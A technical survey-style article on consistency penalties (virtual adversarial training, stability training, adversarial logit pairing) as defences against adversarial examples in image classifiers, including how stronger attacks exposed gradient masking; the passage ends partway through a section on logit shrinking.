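# Local-consistency penalties as a defence against adversarial examples

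## Adversarial examples and the idea of a consistency penalty

A consistency penalty is a term in a neural network's training loss that grows when the network's outputs differ between an input and its neighbours. Researchers have developed such penalties mainly for image classifiers, as a defence against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly, within a stated limit, so that the network gives a wrong answer. If a classifier's output hardly changes when its input hardly changes, a small alteration cannot change the predicted class. Building a working defence on this idea is difficult, partly because training can lower the penalty without making the network robust, and partly because robustness is hard to measure.

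### Classifiers, perturbations and accuracy

An image classifier takes an image x, which is a list of pixel values, and computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function converts the logits z into probabilities by assigning class i the value exp(z_i) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over all classes j. We write f(x) for the list of these probabilities, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest probability.

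Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). For a given image, they searched for the smallest change, in Euclidean length, that would make a network choose a different class, and they found a barely visible one for every image they tried. One of their networks for handwritten digits misclassified only 1.64% of test images, but adversarial changes of typically 0.058 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero. Random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors. Adversarial examples therefore occupy small regions of the input space that random sampling rarely hits. Until then, many researchers had assumed that a network which classifies an image correctly will also classify very similar images correctly.

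Later work usually fixes the attacker's limit, the perturbation radius ε, in advance. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines an adversarial example for a correctly classified image x as any valid image within distance ε of x that the network puts in another class. The distance is most often the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single pixel value, or the ℓ2 norm, the Euclidean length of the whole change. With ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, the attacker may change every pixel value by up to eight of its 255 steps. The images within distance ε form the "ball" of radius ε around x.

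A classifier's clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs it classifies correctly, and its robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly after a named attack has altered them. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) points out that computing a network's true robust accuracy is NP-hard in general, so no known method does it efficiently for every network. Published robust accuracy depends on the attack used, and an attack can miss adversarial examples that exist. The published figure is therefore an upper bound on the true one, and a stronger attack can only lower the published figure.

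### Adversarial training and PGD

The standard defence is adversarial training, in which the network learns from adversarial examples generated afresh at each step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(f(x + δ), y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, y for the correct label, δ for the attacker's change and E for the average over the training data. In the inner maximisation, the attacker looks for the permitted change that makes the loss largest. In the outer minimisation, the developer chooses weights that keep the loss low even under that change.

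Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack starts from a random point x′ inside the ball, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and repeats the update

x′ ← Π( x′ + α · sign(∇loss(f(x′), y)) )

The sign of the gradient gives the direction to move each pixel value to raise the loss, and α is the step size. The projection Π moves any pixel value outside the ball or the valid range to the nearest permitted value. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an older and weaker attack, takes a single such step from x itself, with α equal to ε.

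To see whether PGD was missing much worse perturbations, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different points, but their final loss values were similar, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that a network robust to PGD would resist any other attack that relies on gradients alone. On CIFAR-10, a data set of small colour photographs in ten classes, their network trained at ε = 8/255 reached 87.3% clean accuracy. Its robust accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps. The same architecture reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training, so adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered images by about eight points. It also took more computing time, because every training step included a seven-step attack.

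### AutoAttack and gradient masking

PGD was a less reliable test than this conjecture suggested. Croce and Hein traced many of its failures to the fixed step size and the usual training loss, cross-entropy. This loss is −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the network assigns to the correct class. Its gradient shrinks towards zero as p_y approaches 1, and can round to exactly zero in floating-point arithmetic. Multiplying all the logits by a large constant pushes p_y towards 1 without changing any predictions. It can therefore make PGD fail without removing any adversarial examples.

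Their remedy, AutoAttack, is a set of four attacks with fixed settings. The first two are versions of PGD that begin with a large step and halve it when progress stalls. The first maximises cross-entropy, and the second maximises a ratio of logit differences, which stays the same when all the logits are scaled by the same factor. The second also targets nine wrong classes in turn. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the prediction. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It tries random changes and keeps those that help, using up to 5,000 queries per image. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

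Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers for all but one model, and the drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13 of them. The robust accuracy of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from Mądry's group fell by only three points, from 47.04% to 44.04%. Measured robustness can depend heavily on the choice of attack. Another CIFAR-10 defence had a clean accuracy of 81.30% and an accuracy of 79.67% under the cross-entropy version of PGD, which would suggest near-complete immunity, but the full set of attacks reduced its accuracy to 40.22%.

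This is a case of gradient masking, in which gradients no longer lead attacks to adversarial examples that still exist, so tests overestimate robustness. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on gradient masking. Some contained operations with no usable derivative, some added randomness at test time, and some ran such long chains of computation that gradients vanished or exploded. Attacks designed around each obstacle defeated six of the seven completely and one partially. The two defences without masking were both forms of adversarial training.

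Athalye and colleagues also listed symptoms that should make a tester suspicious:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one.
- An attack that sees only the network's outputs succeeds more often than one with full access to its weights.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger ε does not raise the attack's success rate.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images.

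These checks can miss cases of masking, and *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats it as a matter of degree.

Consistency penalties are especially prone to this problem. Training can lower the penalty by making the output flat throughout the ball, which removes the adversarial examples. But training can also lower the penalty by flattening the output only at the points where the penalty compares outputs. The adversarial examples then remain, and the flat spots give gradient attacks no direction to follow.

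### The general objective

Most of the methods fit one template. For each training example, the network minimises

loss(f(x), y) + β · D( f(x), f(x′) )

where x′ is a neighbour of x, the discrepancy D measures how far the two outputs differ, and the penalty weight β sets how much that difference counts. Notation varies: the paper that introduced TRADES, a method that trades clean accuracy for stable predictions, writes this weight as 1/λ, while Wei, Zhou and Wu (2023), in *Beyond Empirical Risk Minimization*, write it as λ.

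Unlike the classification loss, the penalty does not require the correct label y, because it measures only how much two outputs differ. It is zero when the outputs agree, even if both are wrong. A network that gives the same probabilities for every image has zero penalty but is useless as a classifier, so the penalty only works alongside a loss that trains the network to distinguish the classes.

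Plain adversarial training, with no consistency penalty, has no separate term of this kind, yet it also smooths the network. Helland and VanHoudnos, in *On the Human-Recognizability Phenomenon of Adversarially Trained Deep Image Classifiers*, show this with a first-order approximation. For a small change δ, the loss at x + δ is roughly the loss at x plus the inner product of δ with the gradient. An attacker with an ℓ∞ limit makes that product as large as possible by moving every pixel value by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign, which adds ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute entries. To this approximation, adversarial training minimises

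loss(f(x), y) + ε · ‖∇loss(f(x), y)‖₁

which is a classification loss plus a penalty on steepness. The approximation is reliable only while ε is small enough for the loss to be nearly straight across the ball. A consistency penalty makes the smoothing term explicit and lets the developer adjust its weight independently of ε.

Four choices distinguish one method from another.

The method can find neighbours of x by adding random noise, which takes little computation but rarely moves x in the directions that matter to an attacker. It can also run a few steps of an attack such as PGD to find the x′ whose output differs most from that of x, which takes several times as much computation. Or it can take neighbours from the data, as Wei and colleagues do with similar training images.

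A consistency penalty would most obviously compare the model's probabilities or logits for an input x with those for its altered copy. Some methods instead compare gradients, or measure how far the loss departs from a straight line near x. Structure-preserving penalties compare relations among several examples, such as their relative distances.

The penalty can measure the discrepancy between the two outputs with squared error, which is the sum of their squared differences, or with KL divergence. KL divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution q departs from another distribution p, and it equals the sum over classes of p_i · log(p_i / q_i). It is zero when the distributions are equal and becomes very large when q gives almost no probability to a class that is likely under p.

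The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty, and setting it to zero gives ordinary training. As β grows, the network becomes more stable but less accurate, until it approaches the useless solution of giving the same output for every input. A suitable value also depends on how the discrepancy is measured, because squared error between probabilities and squared error between logits can differ in scale by orders of magnitude.

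### Why local smoothness should help

The argument for smoothness rests on a short theorem, which Wei and colleagues give in roughly this form. Suppose that for every x′ in a ball around x, and for every class, the probability changes by at most L times the distance between x and x′. Mathematicians call such a function locally Lipschitz, with constant L. Let p_a be the highest class probability at x and p_b the second highest. Then the prediction cannot change at any distance smaller than

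(p_a − p_b) / (2L)

provided the ball extends that far.

To prove this, let x′ lie at distance r from x. Moving from x to x′ changes each class's probability by at most L·r. Class a started at p_a, so its probability at x′ is at least p_a − L·r. Every other class started at p_b or lower, so its probability is at most p_b + L·r. Class a stays ahead as long as p_a − L·r > p_b + L·r, which rearranges to r < (p_a − p_b)/(2L). At exactly that distance, a tie is possible.

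If p_a = 0.8, p_b = 0.1 and L = 7, the safe radius is 0.7/14 = 0.05. At that distance, the probability of class a could drop to 0.45 and that of class b could rise to 0.45. At a distance of 8/255, about 0.031, class a would still have a probability of at least 0.58 and class b at most 0.32.

The comparison with 8/255 is valid only if L is measured in the same norm as the attacker's limit. Suppose L = 7 refers to the ℓ2 norm, while the attacker has an ℓ∞ limit. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 pixel values, and changing all of them by ε gives an ℓ2 change of √3072 · ε, about 55 times ε. The ℓ2 radius of 0.05 then guarantees safety only up to an ℓ∞ radius of about 0.0009, less than a quarter of one pixel step. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) gives the general rule that, against an attacker with an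 ℓp limit, the relevant steepness is the size of the gradient in the dual norm ℓq, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. For ℓ∞ this is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, which also appeared in the approximation of adversarial training.

The factor of 2 allows for the worst case, in which the leading class's score falls and its rival's rises, both as fast as possible. Hein and Andriushchenko get a less pessimistic result by bounding the difference between the two outputs directly. When L limits the Euclidean length of the change in the whole output vector, the gap between two entries can change by at most √2 times that length, so *Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity* (2024) replaces the 2 with √2 for ℓ2 attacks. This would increase the safe radius in the example from 0.05 to about 0.07.

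A small L alone does not protect a prediction. A network that gives its top two classes 0.11 and 0.10, with L = 0.1, has the same safe radius of 0.05 as the confident network with L = 7. A penalty that only lowers the network's confidence shrinks both L and the margin p_a − p_b, so the safe radius does not grow. The objective combines the two terms so that the classification loss can widen the margin while the penalty keeps L small.

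L also only needs to be small near the data. Szegedy and colleagues had already noted that small Lipschitz bounds rule out adversarial examples, but large bounds do not show that any exist. They bounded each layer of AlexNet, an influential image classifier, separately, and multiplying the eight bounds gives nearly 800,000, far too large for a useful guarantee. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) explains that such products grow exponentially with depth, and that a network may be much flatter around a particular image than its global bound suggests. Hein and Andriushchenko write that an ideal robust classifier would be almost constant over large regions and change sharply between them. These sharp changes would make its global Lipschitz constant large, although most images lie nowhere near one. In their experiments, local bounds were up to eight times smaller than global ones.

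Local smoothness need not conflict with accuracy in principle. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) proves that if examples of different classes are always at least 2r apart, some function with local constant 1/r correctly classifies every example and everything within distance r of it. The theorem does not show that training on a limited number of images will find such a function.

Measurements suggest that regularisation, the general name for adding penalties of this sort, can at least reduce L. *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) estimated a constant of 13.70 for an undefended CIFAR-10 network and 1.32 for a regularised one. These estimates come from test images, whereas the theorem requires a bound that holds at every point of the ball. A consistency penalty typically compares x with only one or a few neighbours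 at each training step, so a low penalty does not prove that the network is robust. The margin result explains why the method might work, but testing with strong attacks or a separate proof for the finished network is needed to show whether it did.

### Descent from manifold regularization

Penalising differences between neighbours is an older idea than the study of adversarial examples in deep networks. It comes from semi-supervised learning, in which a few examples have labels and many do not. In *Manifold Regularization*, Belkin, Niyogi and Sindhwani (2006) proposed a family of algorithms that use the unlabelled examples to learn the shape of the data. The assumption is that real data fill only a small part of the input space, a curved surface or "manifold", and that labels seldom change where examples are dense.

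In practice the algorithm links examples in a graph. Each pair of examples i and j receives a weight W_ij, which is larger the closer together they lie, and training adds the penalty

sum over pairs of W_ij · ( f(x_i) − f(x_j) )²

to the loss on the labelled examples. Close pairs with different outputs are expensive, while distant pairs cost little, so labels spread through dense regions and change in the gaps between them. This is already a consistency penalty: the neighbours come from the data, the comparison is between outputs, the discrepancy is squared error, and a weight balances it against the classification loss.

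An attacker, however, does not have to stay on the manifold, the surface where natural images lie. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) discusses one explanation of adversarial examples, which is that they push an input off this surface. A penalty that compares only natural images with one another does not directly constrain the output in directions that leave the manifold. Most penalties designed for robustness therefore construct the neighbour x′ by altering x, and many choose the alteration that changes the output most.

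## Virtual adversarial training: smoothing predictions without labels

Virtual adversarial training (VAT) penalises the difference between a network's output at each input and its output at the nearby point where it differs most. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, designed it to reduce overfitting, in which a network fits its training examples much better than new ones. Stopping attackers was not their main aim, but TRADES and other defences later adopted nearly the same penalty.

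### A penalty that needs no label

For an input x, the penalty is

LDS(x) = max over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε of KL( f(x) ‖ f(x + δ) )

LDS stands for local distributional smoothness. It measures how far the class probabilities can move within the ball, even if the top class stays the same. The 2015 paper puts a minus sign in front, so a higher value means a smoother network. *Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017), the extended version, drops the sign, as does the formula above. VAT averages the penalty over all examples, labelled or not, and weights it by β as usual.

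VAT replaces the correct label y used in adversarial training with the network's current output f(x), called the "virtual" label. If f(x) is wrong, the penalty spreads the wrong answer around x, and only the labelled examples can correct it. Miyato and colleagues illustrated VAT with 8 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled points in the plane. Early in training, the decision boundary ran through clusters of points, where LDS was high. The penalty then pushed the boundary into the gaps between clusters, much as manifold regularization does.

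Each update treats f(x) as a fixed target and adjusts only f(x + δ). This matters most for unlabelled data. Any consistency penalty permits the useless solution of making the same prediction for every input. Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, found that their network learned this solution when the target could move too. It gave every class the same probability on the unlabelled images, and its test accuracy stayed close to chance.

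A penalty that needs no labels could still help a defence. A network can misclassify an altered input x′ only if it already misclassifies the original x or its prediction changes between x and x′. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, use this to bound the error under attack by the clean error plus the share of inputs whose prediction an attacker can change. Estimating the second term takes no labels, so unlabelled images can help to reduce it.

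### Finding the worst direction

The maximum in LDS has no closed form for a neural network, and a gradient attack that starts exactly at x cannot find it. Let D(δ) = KL( f(x) ‖ f(x + δ) ). Since D is never negative and D(0) = 0, D has a minimum at δ = 0, so its gradient there is zero and gives the attack no direction to follow, however fragile the network is. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019), which introduced TRADES, avoids this problem by starting its multi-step search a tiny random distance from x.

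Miyato and colleagues use the second derivatives instead. With the constant and linear terms both zero, the Taylor expansion of D begins with

D(δ) ≈ ½ · δᵀHδ

where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of D at δ = 0. Among all δ of length ε, this expression is largest when δ points along the leading eigenvector u of H, the direction that H stretches most. If λ₁ is the corresponding eigenvalue, the worst perturbation is roughly ε·u and the penalty is roughly ½ε²λ₁.

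Computing H directly would be far too slow. For a CIFAR-10 image, H has 3,072 rows and columns, or about 9.4 million entries, and the time to find its eigenvectors grows with the cube of the number of pixel values. Power iteration avoids this. It starts from a random unit vector d and repeatedly replaces d with Hd, rescaled to length 1. Each multiplication stretches the part of d that lies along u more than the rest, so d turns towards u.

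The product Hd does not require H itself. It is the rate at which the gradient of D changes along d, which a finite difference approximates as

Hd ≈ ( ∇D(ξd) − ∇D(0) ) / ξ = ∇D(ξd) / ξ

for a very small ξ. Miyato and colleagues set ξ to 10⁻⁶ in the 2017 experiments. The term ∇D(0) disappears because it is zero, and the division by ξ has no effect once d is rescaled. One round of the search therefore has three steps:

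1. Move x a tiny distance ξ in a random direction d.
2. Compute the gradient of D with respect to the pixels at that point, with one backward pass through the network.
3. Rescale the gradient to length ε and use it as δ.

Training then treats δ as a constant and updates the weights. With one round of power iteration, an update takes three backward passes, so VAT needs at most about three times as much computation as ordinary training. More rounds did not reduce the test error. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, it was 14.18% for one round, 14.19% for two and 14.25% for four.

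This is partly because H has at most nine non-zero eigenvalues. The ten class probabilities must sum to 1, so only nine can vary independently. Multiplying d by H once therefore removes its components in the other directions, of which there are at least 3,063. Miyato and colleagues infer that λ₁ was also much larger than the second eigenvalue in their networks, but warn that this need not hold for other data or models.

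### A two-dimensional example

A two-class classifier might give the point (x₁, x₂) a probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−s)) of belonging to class 1, where s = 3x₁ + 4x₂. At x = (1, −0.5), the score s is 1 and p is about 0.731. The Hessian is p(1 − p), about 0.197, times the matrix with rows (9, 12) and (12, 16).

The power iteration starts from d = (1, 0). Multiplying by H gives 0.197 · (9, 12), and rescaling to length 1 gives (0.6, 0.8). This is exactly the direction in which the score rises fastest. With ε = 0.1, the estimated penalty is ½ · 0.197 · 25 · 0.01, or about 0.0246.

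One round finds u exactly here because this Hessian has only one non-zero eigenvalue. If the eigenvalues were 9 and 1, and d started halfway between the two eigenvectors, one round would bring it within about 6 degrees of u, and a second round would bring it within 1 degree.

The approximation gives δ and −δ the same penalty, but their true KL divergences differ. In the example, moving 0.1 along (0.6, 0.8) raises the score to 1.5 and gives a KL divergence of 0.0226, while moving the opposite way lowers the score to 0.5 and gives 0.0263. This difference hardly matters at ε = 0.1. At ε = 0.3, however, the first move raises the score to 2.5 and makes the classifier more confident, while the opposite move lowers it to −0.5 and changes the predicted class. A search that stops after one round can return the harmless direction and miss an adversarial example in the opposite direction.

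### Random neighbours and stability training

The quadratic approximation shows how much weaker random noise is as a test. VAT penalises the largest eigenvalue of H, while random directions penalise the average of all the eigenvalues. For a ten-class network on CIFAR-10, at most nine of the 3,072 eigenvalues are non-zero. A random perturbation of length ε therefore produces, on average, at most 9/3,072 (about 0.3%) of the worst-case penalty.

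A larger β can offset the smaller average, but not the noise from sampling different directions. Miyato and colleagues tested whether this noise explained the gap. On the MNIST handwritten digits, they tuned β for random perturbations and averaged over nine of them at each update, which made the gradient about as steady as VAT's. VAT with β = 1 still did better, so the choice of direction itself mattered. In *Adversarial Lipschitz Regularization*, Terjék (2019) similarly argues that the change between randomly chosen pairs of inputs is far less steep than the network's maximum. He used a VAT-style search to make a direct penalty on steepness work in training image generators.

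Stability training is the best-known penalty that uses random neighbours. In *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training*, Zheng, Song and colleagues (2016) add independent Gaussian noise to every pixel and penalise the difference between the network's outputs on the clean and noisy images. They compute the classification loss only on the clean image, because training on noisy images as ordinary examples made their network underfit. On an image-ranking task, training on noisy images in that way lowered the score from 7,312 to 5,065 at the highest noise level.

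They designed the method for everyday distortions such as compression, resizing and cropping, and it worked on these. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, it raised accuracy on heavily compressed JPEG images from 61.1% to 67.9% and left accuracy on the originals almost unchanged, at 77.9% compared with 77.8%. Laermann, Samek and Strodthoff (2019), in *Achieving Generalizable Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Stability Training*, later found that it protected against a broader range of distortions than data augmentation, which trains the network on distorted copies. They also tested it on adversarial examples, but they compared it with data augmentation, which is a much weaker defence than adversarial training.

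Stability training gave almost no protection against a deliberate attacker. Zhang and colleagues trained a large CIFAR-10 network with it and attacked the network with 20 steps of PGD at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.031, about 8/255. Clean accuracy was 94.64%, close to the 95.29% of an ordinary network with the same design, but robust accuracy was 0.15%. Plain adversarial training kept robust accuracy at about 47% under the same attack. Stability training had made the network stable in the directions sampled by the noise, but PGD found other directions that changed its predictions.

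### Error rates on unaltered images

Most of the evidence for VAT concerns accuracy on unaltered test images. The table gives test error rates from Miyato and colleagues, with the same network in each row. SVHN is a data set of photographed house numbers. The random version uses a random direction instead of the worst one.

| Data set and labels used | No penalty | Random direction | VAT |
|---|---|---|---|
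| MNIST, 60,000 labels | 1.11% | 0.84% | 0.64% |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 labels | 6.67% | 6.30% | 5.81% |
| MNIST, 100 labels | – | 6.81% | 1.36% |
| SVHN, 1,000 labels | – | 8.41% | 6.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | – | 18.56% | 14.87% |

The gains over random directions are largest in absolute terms when labels are scarce, as expected of a penalty that can use unlabelled images. A larger network reduced the errors to 5.77% on SVHN and 14.18% on CIFAR-10. Adding a second term, which favours confident predictions, reduced them to 4.28% and 13.15%, compared with 5.43% and 16.55% for the best earlier results in the paper's comparison. Also training on shifted and mirrored images reduced the errors to 3.86% and 10.55%, again better than the competing methods of the time.

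On MNIST with all its labels, VAT did slightly better than adversarial training with single-step perturbations, which had an error of 0.71% under an ℓ2 limit and 0.79% under an ℓ∞ limit. Together these results are good evidence that worst-case smoothing improves generalisation. They do not measure robustness to attack, because the test images were unaltered.

In these experiments ε was also tuned as a hyperparameter rather than set as a limit on an attacker. For small ε the penalty is roughly ½βε²λ₁, so changing ε has much the same effect as changing β. Miyato and colleagues fixed β at 1 and chose the ε with the best validation accuracy. On CIFAR-10 this ε was large enough to make the perturbed images almost unrecognisable.

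### Resistance to multi-step attacks

The 2017 paper includes one test of robustness. Miyato and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with and without VAT, generated virtual adversarial examples from each, and tested both networks on both sets. When the perturbations were small enough to leave the images recognisable, the VAT network made far fewer errors on either set. But this test is much easier than PGD, because the examples came from the same search that VAT uses in training, which optimises a local approximation and ignores the correct label.

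Zhai and colleagues ran such a test on a close variant of VAT. They trained on a few thousand labelled CIFAR-10 images and used the rest of the training set without labels. The search for x′ maximised the loss on the true class for labelled images and on the class the network currently predicted for unlabelled ones. They ran the search with seven steps and with one, which they describe as almost equivalent to the original VAT. The table shows accuracy on clean images and under seven-step PGD with ε = 8/255.

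| Labels | Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | Adversarial training, labelled images only | 60.57% | 30.54% |
| 5,000 | One-step search, all images | 67.14% | 0.12% |
| 5,000 | Seven-step search, all images | 60.46% | 33.54% |
| 10,000 | Adversarial training, labelled images only | 73.79% | 37.48% |
| 10,000 | One-step search, all images | 78.64% | 2.27% |
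| 10,000 | Seven-step search, all images | 73.35% | 42.48% |

The one-step version had the best clean accuracy and almost no robustness. A seven-step attack is fairly weak by later standards, so a stronger one could lower the seven-step version's results, but the one-step version's results could hardly fall further. The comparison is not a pure test of VAT, since it used an ℓ∞ limit and hard class labels instead of VAT's ℓ2 limit and KL divergence. The distance searched may also have affected the results. The seven-step search moved 2/255 per step, and if the one-step search used the same step size, it covered only a quarter of the attacker's radius.

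Uesato and colleagues made a closer comparison, keeping the same KL penalty and changing mainly the search for the perturbation. They adapted VAT to the ℓ∞ ball by taking a single gradient-sign step of length ε, and compared this with ten steps of PGD. With 4,000 labelled and 32,000 unlabelled CIFAR-10 images, the ten-step version's robust accuracy under a 20-step attack was 6.4 percentage points higher. On SVHN it was 1.6 points higher.

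On CIFAR-10, their one-step version still beat the baselines trained without unlabelled data by about 6.5 points. The most likely reason Zhai and colleagues got a different result is that they used a single step for both labelled and unlabelled images. Uesato and colleagues trained on labelled images with a ten-step attack in their own method, and apparently did the same for the VAT comparison. A one-step penalty can thus add some robustness to a network that already gets multi-step adversarial training, but there is little sign that it can provide robustness by itself.

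## Adversarial logit pairing and how its robustness claim failed

Like VAT, adversarial logit pairing (ALP) penalises the difference between a network's outputs for an input and for an altered copy of it. But ALP compares logits instead of probabilities, and it finds the copy with a multi-step attack. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) reported far higher robustness on ImageNet than any earlier defence. By the end of that year, two other groups had attacked released ALP models with longer runs of PGD and reduced their robust accuracy almost to zero.

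### The pairing loss and its cheap variants

Let z(x) be the network's logits for an image x. For a batch of m training images x_i with altered copies x̃_i, ALP minimises

classification loss + β · (1/m) · sum over i of ‖ z(x_i) − z(x̃_i) ‖²

The version that Kannan and colleagues recommend applies the classification loss in equal parts to clean images and to copies altered by PGD. Adversarial training alone teaches the network that an altered photograph of a cat is still a cat, but not that it resembles that particular photograph. They hoped that the extra signal from logit pairing would make the network rely on meaningful features, such as the position of the ears. They also tried VAT's KL penalty on MNIST, where it improved on adversarial training but did consistently worse than ALP.

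As a control, Kannan et al. tested clean logit pairing, which penalises the squared difference between the logits of two randomly chosen clean images. The two images usually belong to different classes, so the usual argument for consistency does not apply. To their surprise, the network still appeared robust. They suspected that the penalty worked by keeping the logits small, so they tried penalising the size of the logits directly, which they called logit squeezing. Both variants add Gaussian noise to the training images but run no attack during training, so they need little more computation than ordinary training.

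On MNIST, under a 40-step attack with ε = 0.3, logit squeezing reached 86.4% robust accuracy, compared with 93.2% for adversarial training and 96.4% for ALP. Noise alone gave about 25%. On SVHN, under a 10-step attack with ε = 12/255, clean logit pairing reached 39.1%, adversarial training 44.4% and ALP 46.9%.

### The ImageNet claim

In the ImageNet tests, the attacker had full access to the network's weights and an ℓ∞ limit of 16/255. The attacks were targeted, meaning that the attacker tried to make the network predict a specific wrong class, chosen either at random or as the one the network rated least likely. Kannan and colleagues used at most ten steps, each of at most 2/255, and counted an image as correct if the network still predicted its true class.

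Under the worst of these attacks, ALP reached 27.9% accuracy, compared with 3.9% for adversarial training without pairing and 1.5% for the best earlier defence. A second architecture trained with ALP reached 30.2%. Clean accuracy fell slightly, to 72%.

A targeted attack is easier to resist than an untargeted one, which succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class. Kannan and colleagues chose a targeted attack because an untargeted attack on ImageNet can succeed by making the model confuse two similar breeds of dog, which they considered an unimportant error. Limiting the attack to ten steps turned out to matter much more than making it targeted.

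### More steps against the released model

Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, tested an ImageNet model that Kannan and colleagues had released. They first raised the number of PGD steps in the evaluation code released with the model from the default of 20 to 100, which significantly reduced accuracy. They then wrote their own standard PGD attack and ran it until it converged or reached 1,000 steps.

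Under a targeted attack with random target classes and ε = 16/255, the network classified 0.6% of images correctly and assigned 98.6% to the attacker's target class. An untargeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%. An undefended network did about equally badly at this ε.

Engstrom and colleagues also plotted the loss around individual test images, with one axis along the sign of the gradient and the other in a random direction. For some images, ALP had lowered the loss close to the image and made the surrounding loss surface bumpier. Attacks on the ALP network took more steps to converge but still succeeded.

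"Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing" identified two departures from the min-max problem behind adversarial training. In the objective the paper analysed, the classification loss covered only clean images. The attack used in training was also targeted, so it raised the probability of one chosen class instead of maximising the loss on the true class.

The result may not hold for every form of ALP. Kannan and colleagues accepted it, but told Engstrom's group that the published figures came from different, unreleased models. The tested model's classification loss also used only clean images, whereas Kannan and colleagues mainly recommended combining pairing with adversarial training.

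### Results by data set and attack setting

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, tested that combination and the two variants that need less computation. They trained networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, and varied the attack's step size, number of steps and number of random starts. They counted an image as robust only if the attack failed from every start.

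The table gives robust accuracy under a default attack and under the strongest one. On MNIST, with ε = 0.3, the default attack took 40 steps of 0.01 from one start, and the strongest took 200 steps of about 0.2 from 10,000 starts. On the other two data sets, with ε = 16/255, the default attack took ten steps of 2/255 from one start, and the strongest took 400 steps of 4/255 from 100 starts. The Tiny ImageNet attacks were targeted. "Mixed" means that half of the training images were adversarial.

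| Training | MNIST: default → strongest | CIFAR-10: default → strongest | Tiny ImageNet: default → strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 3.9% → 0.4% |
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% → 4.1% | 2.8% → 0.0% | 12.2% → 0.7% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% → 5.0% | 27.0% → 1.7% | 12.8% → 0.8% |
| ALP, classes learned from clean images | 96.0% → 88.9% | 23.6% → 10.7% | 17.2% → 0.8% |
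| Mixed adversarial training | 95.6% → 88.2% | 18.6% → 7.3% | 25.1% → 9.4% |
| Mixed adversarial training with ALP | 97.2% → 89.9% | 21.8% → 10.5% | 26.3% → 13.5% |
| Adversarial images only | 95.2% → 88.0% | 16.0% → 6.7% | 25.5% → 16.3% |
| Adversarial images only, with ALP | 96.6% → 85.7% | 19.0% → 6.4% | 25.4% → 16.5% |

The variants that take little computation lost nearly all their apparent robustness on every data set. Mosbach and colleagues concluded that these variants mainly made adversarial examples harder for gradient attacks to find. They also tested a model that Kannan's group had fine-tuned on Tiny ImageNet, and its accuracy fell from 31.8% to 3.6%.

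ALP held up better, at least on the two easier data sets. Adding it to mixed adversarial training raised robust accuracy under the strongest attack by 1.7 points on MNIST, 3.2 on CIFAR-10 and 4.1 on Tiny ImageNet. But when all the training images were adversarial, adding ALP changed robust accuracy by −2.3, −0.3 and +0.2 points. Each figure comes from 1,000 test images, so differences of a point or two may be chance. Mosbach and colleagues were unsure whether ALP's gains reflected real robustness or a loss surface that even their strongest attack could not search properly.

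### How the penalty can fall without robustness

The simplest way to reduce the squared difference between two sets of logits is to shrink the logits. Suppose a two-class network gives an image the logits (10, 0) and its altered copy (4, 6), so the attack succeeds. The squared difference is 36 + 36 = 72. Dividing all the network's logits by 10 gives (1, 0) and (0.4, 0.6), which reduces the penalty a hundredfold to 0.72. The network still misclassifies the copy and every other adversarial example that fooled it before.

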